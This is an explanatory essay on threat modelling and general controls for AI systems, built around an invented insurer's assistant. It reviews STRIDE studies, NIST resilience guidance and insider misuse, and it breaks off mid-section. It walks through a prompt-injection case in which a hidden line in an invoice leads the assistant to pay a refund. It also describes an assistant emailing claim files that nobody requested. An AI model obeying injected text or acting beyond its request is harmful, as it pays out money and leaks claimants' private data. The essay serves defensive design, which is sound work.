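# Designing security controls for AI systems when the specific threat is unknown

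## Threat models and controls that do not depend on naming the threat

A security control is any technical or organisational measure that prevents, limits, detects or repairs harm to a system. A password is a control, and so is a rule that two people must approve a large payment. Organisations usually list the threats to a system and then choose controls for each one. This method works less well for systems that use artificial intelligence (AI), because they act on ordinary language, they do not behave the same way every time, and their users can misuse them in ways that no designer listed. Designers therefore also need controls that limit harm whichever attack or mistake causes it.

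The difficulty is older than AI. *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri et al., 2021), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reprints a passage from NASA's 2011 safety handbook. According to NASA, engineers had assumed that a system was safe if they had searched for hazards as thoroughly as they could and attached at least one control to every hazard they found. This had worked reasonably well for known risks, but NASA no longer thought it enough for systems that were growing more complex and expensive.

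### The basic terms

An invented insurer makes the terms easier to hold on to. It has 400 staff and an AI assistant, which runs on an outside supplier's model. The assistant reads 200,000 claim files, sends emails and pays refunds. (Neither the company nor its figures are real, so they can illustrate a point but cannot prove one.)

An asset is anything of value to the people who depend on a system. Ross and colleagues count reputation as an asset along with equipment and data, so the insurer's assets include the money it can pay out, the claim files, its ability to settle claims on time, and its reputation.

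A threat is a person, program or event that could harm a system, together with the way it would do so. Examples include a customer who submits a forged invoice to get a refund and a supplier's update that makes the assistant misread amounts. Security writers define the word differently. NIST's glossary entry *cyber threat* covers any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation's operations through an information system. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat as an action that can cause harm, and adds that some specialists use the word for the attacker. Including both the attacker and the method in the definition helps because a list of threats can get only one of them right.

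A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat can use. If the refund service will pay into any bank account, that is a vulnerability even when nobody exploits it. A control can remove the weakness, for example by making the service pay only into the account named on the policy, or leave it in place and limit the loss.

A threat model is a structured list of what could go wrong with a system, based on a description of the system and assumptions about attackers. NIST defines *threat modeling* as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. In *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft, Souppaya and Scarfone (2016) offer it to organisations that would otherwise rely solely on conventional "best practice" advice. Their approach is useful because no general checklist can show that the insurer's money leaves through the refund service.

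### How a team makes a threat model

Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, reduces threat modeling to four questions. The first is "What are we working on?" The others are what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether the team did the job well.

Adam Shostack is a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, and many practitioners use his questions, though not always in his words. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) gives the first question as "What are we building?" Shostack dislikes that version because it suggests that a team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are expensive to change, rather than just the part it is working on now. The insurer has another reason to avoid that wording, because it rents its model and built little of its assistant.

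In answer to the third question, a team can reduce a risk, remove it by dropping a feature, accept it, or transfer it to someone else, for instance by buying insurance. The fourth question began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found some threats. It grew to include whether the team would do the exercise again. Shostack also suggests looking over time at incident reports and at the results of penetration tests, in which hired testers attack the system. Of his checks, these are the most likely to reveal a threat that nobody on the team had thought of.

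In practice, threat modeling is fairly informal. Yskout and colleagues studied 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian security firm, ran for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. About ten people typically took part in a project. They sketched the system on a whiteboard, an expert tidied the sketch, the group met again to look for threats, and the expert ranked the threats they found. The projects took an average of about 69 hours of expert time, though this varied widely. When the system changed, repeating the whole process was often the only practical option.

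STRIDE, a Microsoft method about as old as systematic threat modelling, gives the second question more structure by checking each part of a system against six categories of threat. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen break it into four steps in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*.

The analyst first draws a data flow diagram showing external entities (the people and outside systems at the edges), processes (running programs), data stores, and the data flows between them. At the insurer, policyholders and staff are external entities, the assistant and the refund service are processes, and the claim files are a data store. *Threat Modeling*, an article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues on Microsoft's security staff, adds trust boundaries, which separate what the team trusts from what it does not, and acknowledges that they are perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram.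 The analyst also writes down the security assumptions at this step, for example that users log in before they reach the assistant.

The analyst then maps each element of the diagram to the categories that apply to it.

| Category | What happens | Elements | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as a legitimate user or program | External entities, processes | A fraudster writes as a policyholder |
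| Tampering | Someone alters data or software without permission | Data flows, data stores, processes | An outsider changes the bank details in a claim file |
| Repudiation | Someone can plausibly deny an action | External entities, processes | A claims handler denies having ordered a refund |
| Information disclosure | Private information reaches the wrong person | Data flows, data stores, processes | A stranger obtains a claimant's medical report |
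| Denial of service | Intended users lose access | Data flows, data stores, processes | A flood of emails stops the assistant from handling claims |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains access that the system normally protects | Processes | A policyholder triggers a refund that only staff may order |

In the third step, the analyst identifies concrete threats using the 12 "threat trees" in STRIDE's reference book. These are branching checklists of typical attacks, and the analyst works through the ones that fit each pairing of element and category. The analyst also discards threats that conflict with the assumptions from the first step, then documents the rest in the last step. STRIDE does not require a particular format, so Scandariato and colleagues used misuse cases, which are short, structured accounts of an abuse that also note where someone could prevent or detect it.

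### What an AI system adds to the diagram

Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* advises teams to map how a system assembles its prompts, what it remembers, which tools it can call, what outside data it takes in and where a human must approve. For the insurer, the parts that need protection are these:

- the model, which turns input text into output text and which the insurer cannot inspect closely;
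- the prompts, meaning the insurer's standing instructions to the model and the requests that staff type in;
- the retrieved documents, here the claim files that the assistant looks up and adds to the prompt;
- the tools, which are the software functions for sending an email or paying a refund;
- the credentials, the keys and passwords that open the email system and the payment service to the assistant;
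- the logs, without which nobody can reconstruct what happened;
- the supplier, who can change the model, suffer a breach or go out of business.

The assistant is an agent because it has tools, which let it take actions through software as well as produce text. If it misreads a claim, it may send the money, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

Agents also make prompt injection more dangerous. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an AI system reads to make the system follow their instructions. Suppose a claimant adds a line to a repair invoice, in white text on a white page, telling any AI system that reads it to approve a full refund at once. When an employee asks the insurer's assistant to summarise the claim, the assistant fetches the invoice, and the hidden line enters the model's input alongside the insurer's instructions. If the model follows the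 hidden line, the assistant pays the refund using its own valid credentials, and the payment service receives an ordinary request from an authorised program.

Older software separates instructions from data more firmly. A database can normally store a customer's letter containing the word "delete" without deleting anything. Microsoft traces the weakness to systems that interpret natural language as instructions, which blurs the distinction between the data path and the control path. A STRIDE team might file the invoice under tampering or elevation of privilege, but the choice hardly matters as long as the invoice gets onto the list. Hernan and colleagues tell readers not to worry too much about such labels.

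### Four meanings of "unknown threat"

People use the phrase "unknown threat" for at least four different situations, which call for different remedies.

A team sometimes misses a threat that other people already know about. Prompt injection appears in Microsoft's published guidance, but a group of claims managers and database administrators could finish a threat model without it. Hernan and colleagues warn that a threat model can contain only what its makers know and remember while they work. More time, an outside expert or a better checklist helps a team find such threats, though the students Scandariato and colleagues observed overlooked many threats even when using STRIDE.

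An excluded threat is one that somebody noticed but then ruled out because of an assumption. STRIDE deliberately allows assumptions, since without them the list of threats would never end. If the insurer's team writes down that staff use the assistant only for their work, it excludes every threat that begins with a curious or careless employee before anyone weighs it. The team already knew such threats were possible, so to recover them someone has to check whether the assumption is true.

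A rerouted threat is a familiar threat that arrives by an unexpected route. For example, insurers know about refund fraud, but a fraudster might get his refund through a hidden line in an invoice, a route the fraud department does not watch. Hernan and colleagues observe that threats often appear only when people connect systems, because the connection breaks an assumption that one of the systems relied on. They mention software that was never meant for the internet but is later connected to it.

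Last, a threat may be new to everyone. Prompt injection was once in that position. Nobody can give a current example, for obvious reasons.

The insurer's team cannot tell a known threat it missed from a new one, because neither is on its list. A control that works against an attack nobody has imagined will also work against one that is known elsewhere but not to this team. The case for controls that do not depend on the list therefore does not require wholly novel attacks to be common, which is hard to show.

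The four situations also differ in how well anyone can estimate the threat's probability. Economists call a situation risk if probabilities can be attached to the outcomes, and uncertainty otherwise. Security practitioners tend to assume they are dealing with risk, and the definition that Ross and colleagues adopt makes it typically a function of an event's likelihood and impact. A missed threat may well fit that definition, since other insurers or the police may have counts that the team has never asked for. An excluded threat always had a probability, which the team in effect set to zero. For a rerouted threat, the insurer may have decent figures for the harm, such as the yearly amount of refund fraud, but none for the route. Any probability given to a new threat is a guess, because there is no record of it.

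Even good counts of how often a flaw is triggered by accident are a poor guide to how often an attacker will trigger it. Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker can set up the exact conditions that trigger a flaw, even if chance would trigger it only once in a billion uses.

The size of a loss is often much easier to know than its likelihood. The insurer can find out how much money its refund service can pay out in a day, even though it cannot say how likely an unknown attack is to reach that service next year.

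### Attack-specific and general controls

An attack-specific control recognises or blocks a particular known attack, while a general control limits or repairs a harm regardless of which attack or mistake causes it.

The insurer could put a filter in front of the assistant to block incoming text that matches known malicious prompts, or patterns that a programmer or a trained classifier has drawn from them. Alternatively, it could set a daily cap on the refunds that the assistant can pay. The payment service would keep a running total, refuse any refund that would exceed the cap, and pass the request to a person. The cap applies regardless of why the assistant made the request, whether because of a hidden instruction in an invoice, a misplaced decimal point or a dishonest claims handler.

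When the filter works, the insurer loses nothing, whereas under the cap an attacker can take everything up to the limit and return the next day if nobody has noticed. The cap also delays honest refunds after a bad storm. It is therefore a poor replacement for the filter, but it limits the loss when the filter misses something. The distinction between the two types of control is not perfectly sharp, since a good classifier may catch some attacks that look unlike its examples.

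A general control can limit a particular harm whatever its cause, but it does not cover every harm. The cap, for example, does not stop the assistant from emailing a medical report to a stranger. Someone still has to list the harms, and that list can have gaps. It is easier to manage than a list of attacks, though, because it starts from the insurer's own assets and nobody has to guess how a stranger might attack.

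A designer can compare controls of either type by listing what must be true of the attacker and of the system for each control to work.

The filter works only if the attacker's wording is close enough to something in the collection. All text that reaches the model, including retrieved claim files, must also pass through the filter, and someone must keep the collection up to date.

The refund cap works only if the attacker wants money, takes it through refunds, and cannot change the cap. It also depends on every refund going through the payment service. The assistant's credentials must not allow payment by any other route, the running total must be correct, and the cap must be below a loss the insurer can bear.

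General controls also rest on assumptions, and the cap's list is, if anything, longer than the filter's. The lists differ mainly in who can check them. Most of the cap's conditions concern the insurer's own systems, and an engineer can test several of them in an afternoon by requesting a refund above the limit and looking for other ways to issue a payment. The filter depends on how a stranger will phrase a sentence, which the insurer cannot settle by testing. However, an employee with administrator rights over the payment service can break the cap's conditions in a minute.

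### Planning for an attacker who is already inside

In their handbook, NIST Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2, Ross and colleagues assume that an attacker will get past a system's defences and stay. They argue that modern systems are so large and complex that attackers will always find some weakness, and they cite incidents in which intruders went undiscovered for months or years. They want systems to be resilient, which means keeping essential functions running during an attack or failure and recovering afterwards. They divide resilience into four goals.

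- Anticipate: stay prepared for trouble. The insurer decides in advance who may switch the assistant off, and how.
- Withstand: keep essential functions going despite the trouble. Staff can still settle urgent claims by hand.
- Recover: restore functions during and after it. The hard part, in the handbook's account, is knowing how far to trust the restored data.
- Adapt: change the functions or the technology behind them as threats and circumstances change. The insurer might take the refund tool away from the assistant for good.

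The handbook notes that "Detection is not required" for the goal of withstanding. Essential work should continue whether an intruder goes unnoticed or staff notice the effects and blame a user's error. Many of the techniques that Ross and colleagues recommend also help whether or not anyone has spotted the intruder, such as keeping protected spare copies of critical resources and separating critical parts of a system from less trustworthy ones. Of their 14 techniques, 12 apply to accidents, floods and human error as well as to attacks. The exceptions are deception and unpredictability, which make sense only against an opponent.

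All this is engineering guidance, and its central premise is a planning assumption, not an experimental result. It may also seem excessive for a company of 400 people, because Ross and colleagues mainly have in mind advanced persistent threats, adversaries who are skilled, well funded, adaptable, and willing to keep trying for years. They answer that systems designed against such adversaries also cope with a wide range of less serious problems. That is plausible for backups, which help after a break-in or a fire.

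This is less obviously true of the insurer's own staff. The handbook's glossary excludes insiders, the people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or data, from the term "advanced persistent threat". An attacker who takes over a real user's account may, according to the glossary, be impossible to tell apart from an insider. However, the insurer's 400 insiders have no defences to get past in the first place.

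## Why threat models leave some risks out

The insurer's team could put the company's own staff on its list of threats. STRIDE allows this, and Scandariato and colleagues told the students in their study to consider insiders as well as outsiders. But there is an argument that lists made this way will keep leaving out the same kinds of threat, however hard the team works. The argument has three premises.

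1. A threat model leads only to controls for the threats on its list.
2. The list comes from a catalogue of known threats, a diagram of the system and a set of assumptions.
3. Each of these sources omits a class of threat. The catalogue lacks attacks that nobody has recorded yet, the diagram lacks whatever the team did not draw, and the assumptions remove whatever the team trusts.

If the premises are true, the omissions are systematic. A second team using the same method would miss the same risks, and another week of work would not reveal them. If carelessness were the cause, each team would miss different risks.

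### Controls that stop unlisted threats

A general control also works against threats that nobody listed, so the first premise is too strong. If the insurer adopts its refund cap for forged invoices, the cap will also limit the loss from a supplier's faulty update.

Threat modelling can even lead a team to add controls of this sort. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues had four teams of students write security requirements for a system before and after applying STRIDE. On the first attempt, every team neglected authentication (how the system checks who a user is), although the assignment explicitly asked for it. The teams wrote rules about who could read or change what, but did not plan for a rule failing. After applying STRIDE, they routinely added a second layer of protection. Some required stored data to be encrypted in case an insider got around the access rules.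 There were only four teams and no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from doing the task a second time. Scandariato and colleagues call these observations preliminary.

A threat model gives a team reasons to choose or keep a control only for the threats it lists. If refund fraud falls for several years, an insurer might raise its cap on refunds to spare honest customers delays. Nobody would object that the cap was also the only protection against a faulty update, because no document mentions faulty updates.

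The second premise needs a small addition, since the people who take part in threat modelling know things that no catalogue contains. An experienced claims handler may describe a trick that the security staff have never heard of, but only if someone invites her to take part.

### What the catalogue misses

Scandariato and colleagues measured how much of STRIDE's threat catalogue analysts manage to use. Over three years, 57 final-year master's students in computer science applied the method to a system that news publishers use to produce digital editions and deliver them to subscribers. The main study covers the first two years, when 41 students worked in 10 teams. They had three lectures, a four-hour lab session and about ten days to finish the work at home. Two experts marked the reports independently and settled their few disagreements by discussion.

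On average, a team found 21.1 valid threats, reported 4.9 invalid ones and overlooked 38.7. Precision, the share of reported threats that were valid, averaged 0.81. Recall, the share of applicable threats that the team found, averaged 0.36. In the third year, four more teams analysed a version of the system that already had login and access controls. Their precision was 0.76 and their recall 0.31, though only one of the experts marked those reports.

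Teams that spent more time did not find more threats. Most students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and discussions at the final exams showed that they did not realise how much they had missed. Teams that found the search harder tended to find more threats.

Students with no practical experience of STRIDE may well do worse than professionals, but these students had more training than many practitioners get. Scandariato and colleagues cite a report from Microsoft that most practitioners there had at most two hours of training in threat modelling.

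These figures show that threat models are incomplete, but they are poor evidence that the omissions are systematic. The experts looked for a pattern in the two categories with the most misses, information disclosure and denial of service, and found no threat that teams kept forgetting. One team found 8 threats and missed 52, but another found 53 and missed 2, so STRIDE itself does not prevent a team from finding nearly all of them. A second team would probably have found some of the threats that the first team missed.

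The study could not have detected a gap in STRIDE's catalogue of threat trees, because the experts used that catalogue to mark the reports. They counted a threat as overlooked if it appeared in the trees, applied to the system, and had no example in the team's report. They accepted a reported threat as valid only if it clearly matched an entry in the trees. So a threat outside the trees could not count as overlooked, and a team that thought of one got no credit for it.

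The experts suspected that the number of possible threats was one cause of the misses. The teams' diagrams had only about 14 elements on average, but STRIDE's mapping of elements to categories gives about 47 pairings for a diagram of that size. Each pairing leads to a threat tree, and a tree for denial of service can have as many as 20 entries. An analyst who applied every relevant entry to every element would have found 214 threats on average. Scandariato and colleagues estimate that one analyst working at the students' pace would need up to 26 working days for the largest diagram. The students coped by treating similar elements as one, which STRIDE's documentation allows.

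The insurer faces this problem whenever it gives its assistant a new tool. A new process with a data flow in each direction adds 12 pairings, which someone has to find time to review.

Catalogues written for AI systems fill some of the older gaps. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) searched the literature for methods that address threats to AI systems and chose three that suit generative AI systems. They applied the three methods to one small or medium-sized company's system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses language models to help produce market reports. They compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, security practitioners' list of major risks for software built on large language models (LLMs).

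All three methods identified leaks of sensitive information, poisoned data and requests that could exhaust the system's computing capacity. Two also identified prompt injection, but the one closest to plain STRIDE did not. None identified supply-chain threats, such as a compromised model from an outside supplier, or excessive agency, the risk that comes from giving an AI system more freedom to act than its task needs. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also report limited support for identifying threats from leaked standing instructions and from other software that uses the model's output unsafely.

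Seven members of the company's development team then read a report on the results and rated the three methods. They had not used the methods themselves, so their ratings are first impressions. All three methods received their lowest ratings for finding socio-technical threats, which arise from the way people and software work together. One example is an employee who approves whatever the model writes without reading it. One developer did credit threat modelling with identifying the risk of data leaks through cloud services, saying "we wouldn't have caught that on our own".

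These gaps look more systematic than the students' misses, because three separately designed methods left out the same categories. But the comparison covers a single system, and Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues restricted it to the AI-assisted processes and the data going in and out of them, which may partly explain why the methods missed the supplier. Because the comparison relied on OWASP's list, it could also reveal only gaps involving threats already known well enough to be listed, such as supply-chain threats and excessive agency.

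### What the diagram leaves out

Employees count as external entities in a STRIDE diagram, so the standard mapping pairs them only with spoofing and repudiation. For the insurer's claims handler, the analyst therefore considers whether someone could pose as her and whether she could deny something she did. The mapping does not lead the analyst to consider whether the handler might paste a claimant's medical report into a chatbot.

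The analyst could still find that threat as information disclosure on the data flow between the claims handler and the chatbot, but only if somebody had drawn the flow. That is unlikely if the handler is using shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use for work without the organisation's approval or knowledge, because the team can't draw a tool it doesn't know about.

The diagram usually shows each supplier as a single box. The insurer's box for its model supplier doesn't show the data that went into the model, the software libraries it depends on, or the other companies that run parts of the service. According to Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, none of the three methods they tested had a catalogue or notation that explicitly covered such components.

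Threats that come from combining components are even harder to see. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, describes a test of STRIDE on equipment that measures the state of a power grid. The method worked well for individual components but can miss threats that arise only when components interact. The invoice with the hidden instruction is one such threat. A program that reads strangers' documents does little damage if it cannot pay anyone, and a program that pays refunds is fairly safe if it takes orders only from staff, so an analyst who checked each separately could miss the danger of connecting them.

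In one variant of STRIDE, the analyst checks the interactions between elements. This should help find risks between neighbouring elements, but the route from the invoice to the payment runs through several elements.

### What the assumptions remove

Analysts rarely want to work through 214 threats, so they use assumptions to shorten the list. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined how they do this, using 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system. The system was an online service that generates documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by email, post or online banking. Master's students made 91 of the models, and security experts made the other five.

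The students used 58% of their assumptions to exclude threats. The experts used 74% of theirs this way, but that is only 28 out of 38, too few to conclude that experts exclude more. The other assumptions mostly explained why a threat was present or how serious it was. Participants had only two and a half hours, and this time pressure may have raised the share of exclusions, but Van Landuyt and Joosen say that teams in industry work under time pressure too.

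Reviewers judged only 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible. For example, one student assumed that delivery reports were useless to attackers, although these reports show whether a recipient has received or read a document. Excluding threats by assumption is therefore a sensible way to keep the work manageable, and a team will usually exclude the right ones.

About 70% of the students' assumptions stated only a condition, such as "passwords are encrypted", without naming the threats that the condition ruled out. If the condition later turns out to be false, the team cannot easily tell which threats to add back to the threat model.

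Few assumptions concerned people. Only about 9% referred to an attacker, even indirectly, and about 12% to trust in an outside party. One participant assumed that employees had been trained in password management and therefore all had strong passwords that they had memorized. With that assumption, the participant ruled out employees who write their passwords on sticky notes or use the same password everywhere.

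The exercise in this study came with a trust boundary already drawn around the system so that participants could concentrate on outside threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen narrowed the task this way to fit the time available, and left out denial of service and elevation of privilege for the same reason. The study therefore cannot show that analysts naturally overlook insiders. It does illustrate how easily a team can exclude them by drawing a single boundary line before identifying any threats, and a company with a deadline has as good a reason to do this as the researchers had.

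Participants also used assumptions to record facts they could not draw in a data flow diagram. Some noted that emails travel over the public internet, and others that copies of a data store sit on several machines. These diagrams have no standard symbol for existing protections, so participants recorded many of those as assumptions too. An analyst who looks only at the diagram will miss this information.

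### When the system changes

Van Landuyt and Joosen found that 65% of the assumptions they collected referred directly to an element of the diagram. Whenever such an element changes, someone has to check the assumption again. Assumptions about trust and attackers can also go out of date even if the system stays the same, because relations with a supplier change and attackers learn new techniques.

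Important changes to an AI assistant may leave the diagram unchanged. Suppose the insurer rewrites the assistant's standing instructions so that it may approve small refunds on its own. The assistant now makes decisions that a person used to make, but every box and arrow stays in place. The diagram also stays the same when the supplier replaces the model with a newer version. A new tool should appear on the diagram, but it will only if whoever connects it tells the people who maintain the threat model.

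Repeating the whole exercise would fix this, but few companies will pay for that much expert time whenever someone edits a paragraph of instructions. Some assumptions are also wrong from the start. For example, a team may believe that a test environment is isolated when it is not.

The conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Teams miss many known threats more or less at random, and more people or better checklists can reduce those misses. Teams also tend to leave out staff, suppliers and combinations of components because of what they draw and whom they agree to trust, and another team with the same diagram and assumptions would probably leave them out too. The evidence for this second kind of omission is thinner. It comes from three methods applied at one company, an exercise whose organisers drew the trust boundary themselves, and the structure of STRIDE's mapping, which anyone can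 check.

### Attempts to repair the method

Risk-first analysis limits how many threats a team has to consider. In ordinary STRIDE, the team lists threats and then ranks them, so it spends much of its time on threats it later discards. In eSTRIDE, a risk-first version, the team first decides which assets matter most and what must not happen to them. It then marks these assets on a diagram of the system, traces them through it, and considers only threats to the most important security goals.

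Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. A team of three automotive industry experts used STRIDE and a team of four used eSTRIDE. Each team had six hours to analyse the same system, which updates a vehicle's control software through a phone app. The STRIDE team found 12 valid threats and the eSTRIDE team found 13. Only four of the STRIDE team's threats were high-priority, and all four were among the eight high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found. The STRIDE team also described 15 threats too vaguely for anyone to assess, and finished about an hour early.

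The study compared only two teams, so a single good analyst could account for the difference. Tuma and colleagues suggest that team dynamics may explain some of the differences in how the teams worked. The later journal version, also called *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, adds a second company whose staff were less experienced in security. Across both companies' 15 participants, those using eSTRIDE again found twice as many high-priority threats.

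Risk-first analysis would help the insurer if it had only an afternoon for the work, but the method saves time by leaving more out. Its users skip elements that they assume existing security already protects, and in the first comparison these shortcuts caused the eSTRIDE team to miss three valid threats of low or medium priority. The method also assumes that serious threats lie near important assets. Tuma and colleagues did not test this assumption, though they found nothing to contradict it. Prompt injection gives some reason to doubt it, since a hidden instruction can arrive in a document that nobody considers valuable, such as an advertising leaflet attached to a claim.

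Software tools can take over some of the routine work. Of the three methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried, only ThreatFinderAI came with a tool. It uses outside collections of AI threats, and the developers rated it highest on every question, including one about the effort of regular use. It still turned up no supply-chain threats. In an older example described by Scandariato and colleagues, a Microsoft prototype produced a very long list of threats from a diagram, which users then had to prune by hand. The tool that replaced it only matched elements to categories and left the search for threats to the analyst.

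Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues see more promise in two newer ideas. Programs can already extract diagrams from source code, and researchers could extend these programs to cover the outside components a system depends on. An LLM could also draft a threat model and update it as the system changes. Together these might solve much of the problem of stale models and forgotten suppliers, but Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues propose them as research directions and have not tested them. An LLM can list many more known attacks than ten people at a whiteboard are likely to remember, but it can make things up, and developers may rely on it too much. A program that reads the insurer's source code won't show what a claims handler does in another browser tab.

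Better records would make it easier to recover excluded threats. Van Landuyt and Joosen want analysts to write down each assumption and the threats it rules out, so that a team can reconsider those threats if the assumption fails. They also want separate models of who might attack and whom the organisation trusts. As they describe it, Shostack's template for assumptions has fields for what happens if the assumption is wrong and for who is following it up. SecureDrop, a system through which whistleblowers send documents to news organisations, publishes its key assumptions so that outsiders can challenge them. For the insurer, one useful entry might be "staff use only the approved assistant; if false, reconsider every threat involving claim files". Such records help only with assumptions that analysts realise they are making.

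The most ambitious repair tries to make the list complete by making its entries more abstract. Anurag Dwivedi of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory objects to lists that rely on past incidents or on intelligence about current attackers. Such lists say little about future attacks, he argues, and if a designer protects a system against only some of the possible attacks, an adversary will look for the others. Dwivedi (2024), in *A Multidimensional Cyber Threat Scenario Enumeration Model for Resilience Engineering*, instead describes every attack along six dimensions:

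- the phase of the system's life (concept, acquisition, or operation and beyond);
- the way in (a network connection, the supply chain or physical access);
- the path to the target (direct, within one security zone or across several);
- the effect (lost confidentiality, integrity or availability);
- the defensive capability that the attacker defeats or finds missing (prevention, detection and response, or recovery);
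- the target (people, processes, or data that is in use, in transit or in storage).

Five dimensions have three options and the last has five, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 = 1,215 scenarios. Dwivedi puts the number of detailed attack paths at around 10<sup>18</sup> when he combines the individual steps in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. A team could plausibly go through 1,215 scenarios, and it could include an attack without knowing how it works. One scenario might be an attack that comes through the supply chain and makes the insurer's data unavailable by defeating its recovery arrangements. That description is too vague to show what to look for in a log, but specific enough to prompt the team to check whether the backups depend on the same supplier.

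Dwivedi claims that the scheme is complete in breadth but leaves fuller validation to later work. One reason to doubt that it is complete is that each scenario begins with an adversary gaining access to the system. An honest employee who puts a claim file into the wrong tool does not fit that description well.

Using the scheme still requires assumptions, since 1,215 scenarios are too many to treat one by one. In Dwivedi's worked example, a designer reduces them to 12 by ruling out whatever seems irrelevant to a particular system. The designer rules out physical access, for instance, because the system's physical interfaces are either well protected or absent. The designer also treats people and processes as trusted, which removes two of the five kinds of target and therefore 486 of the 1,215 scenarios.

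## Employees who misuse AI tools

Dwivedi's designer took people off the list by treating them as trusted. The insurer does much the same when it gives claims handlers access to the claim files they need to settle claims. Insider misuse is the harmful use of such legitimate access. The AI tools that staff use for ordinary work give them new ways to do harm.

### Malice, carelessness and deception

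Security specialists disagree about who counts as an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reserves the word for a person who betrays an organisation's trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. The British government's authority on personnel security used a similarly narrow definition until 2023. Its current definition covers anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, so every employee counts. The broad definition is more useful to a designer, who cannot know in advance which of the insurer's 400 employees will cause harm.

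Employees who misuse their access may be malicious, careless or deceived. A malicious employee wants to cause damage or expects to profit from it, like a handler who collects claimants' bank details to sell. A careless employee wants neither, but mishandles data out of ignorance of a rule or impatience with it. A deceived employee is tricked into the misuse. A caller posing as the IT help desk, for example, might persuade a handler to connect a supposed security assistant to her mailbox. If the caller instead persuades her to reveal her password and logs in himself, he is an outsider, though some surveys count this as an insider incident.

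Employees who handle data carelessly often know they are breaking a rule. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* lists convenience as a motive in 60% of breaches involving intentional misuse of access, which it separates from honest mistakes, and money in 33%. In a common example, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Training can help employees who don't know the rule, but it does little for those who know it and have a deadline to meet.

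Misuse of AI tools is also different from theft of AI. An engineer at an AI company who copies a model's files has stolen a valuable asset, possibly without using any AI. The insurer rents its model, so its staff have no model to steal, but they can use AI in ways that cause other harm, usually to the people in the claim files. The two problems overlap when an employee leaving for a competitor uses an assistant to find and summarise trade secrets.

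### Four cases at the insurer

| Case | Login | Tool | Access to the data | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handler pastes a claimant's medical report into a public chatbot | Valid | Unapproved | Permitted | The report goes to a company with no right to it |
| A manager connects an outside agent to company email | Valid | Unapproved | Permitted | A program that nobody has checked can read every future message |
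| A handler asks the approved assistant about a neighbour's claim | Valid | Approved | Permitted | The handler has no work reason to know |
| The assistant pays the refunds a handler asked for, then emails claim files to repair firms | Valid | Approved | Permitted | Nobody asked for the emails |

The medical report is clearly a case of careless misuse. The harm occurs when the report reaches the chatbot's owner, even if no one there reads it.

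The manager's agent is harder to classify because it may cause no harm for months. Martin and Mercer's wording, "potentially harmful", covers connecting the agent from the start, because the manager has exposed the company's email to a risk that nobody agreed to take. If misuse required actual damage, connecting the agent would count only once something leaked.

A claims handler who looks up his neighbour's claim without a work reason misuses his access, even if the information stays inside the company and he is allowed to open any claim file because colleagues often take over each other's cases. The definition of misuse therefore has to cover the purpose of an action as well as permission for it, or it would excuse all snooping by people with broad access.

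In the last case, the handler used her access properly and was entitled to make the request. She misused nothing, unless she gave the assistant access that the task did not need, but the claimants' files still went to strangers. Some security writers would call the assistant the insider in this case.

### Why access controls miss them

A login check verifies who is asking for a file, and a permission check determines whether that person may have it. All four cases pass both checks, neither of which covers why the person wants the file or what they do with its contents afterwards. Narrower file permissions would hide the neighbour's claim from most staff, but the handler working on it must still be able to open it, and she can then paste it somewhere else.

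Shadow AI accounts are also outside the insurer's control, so it cannot close an account when the employee leaves or delete its contents. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary*, 67% of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-company accounts.

Some AI tools collect data even when the user pastes nothing into them. Verizon found that at the average company, more than 15% of users had installed unauthorised AI extensions in their browsers. These extensions often collect and keep information about what the user is viewing. A claims handler with such an extension could be sending out part of every claim she opens without intending to.

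Each step also looks like ordinary work. Handlers open claims, copy paragraphs and ask questions all day, so a harmful request is easy to miss among the legitimate ones. Verizon says insiders are hard to catch in real time for the same reason, because they often use access that their employer gave them for their jobs.

Verizon describes how North Korean IT workers used stolen identities to get remote jobs in many industries and worked through laptops that local accomplices hosted for them. They passed the interviews and did the work, and some were among their employers' best new recruits. Verizon very roughly estimates that there could be a few thousand of them. Most of the known activity was about collecting wages, and Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that the workers also help state hackers get in. These are not cases of AI misuse, but the employers had the same problem as the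 insurer, since they could not tell from a valid login or a finished piece of work whom they had hired.

### What AI tools change

Insiders took files long before chatbots existed. Martin and Mercer cite Edward Snowden, who exploited and then expanded his access to IT systems to steal huge quantities of classified US government information.

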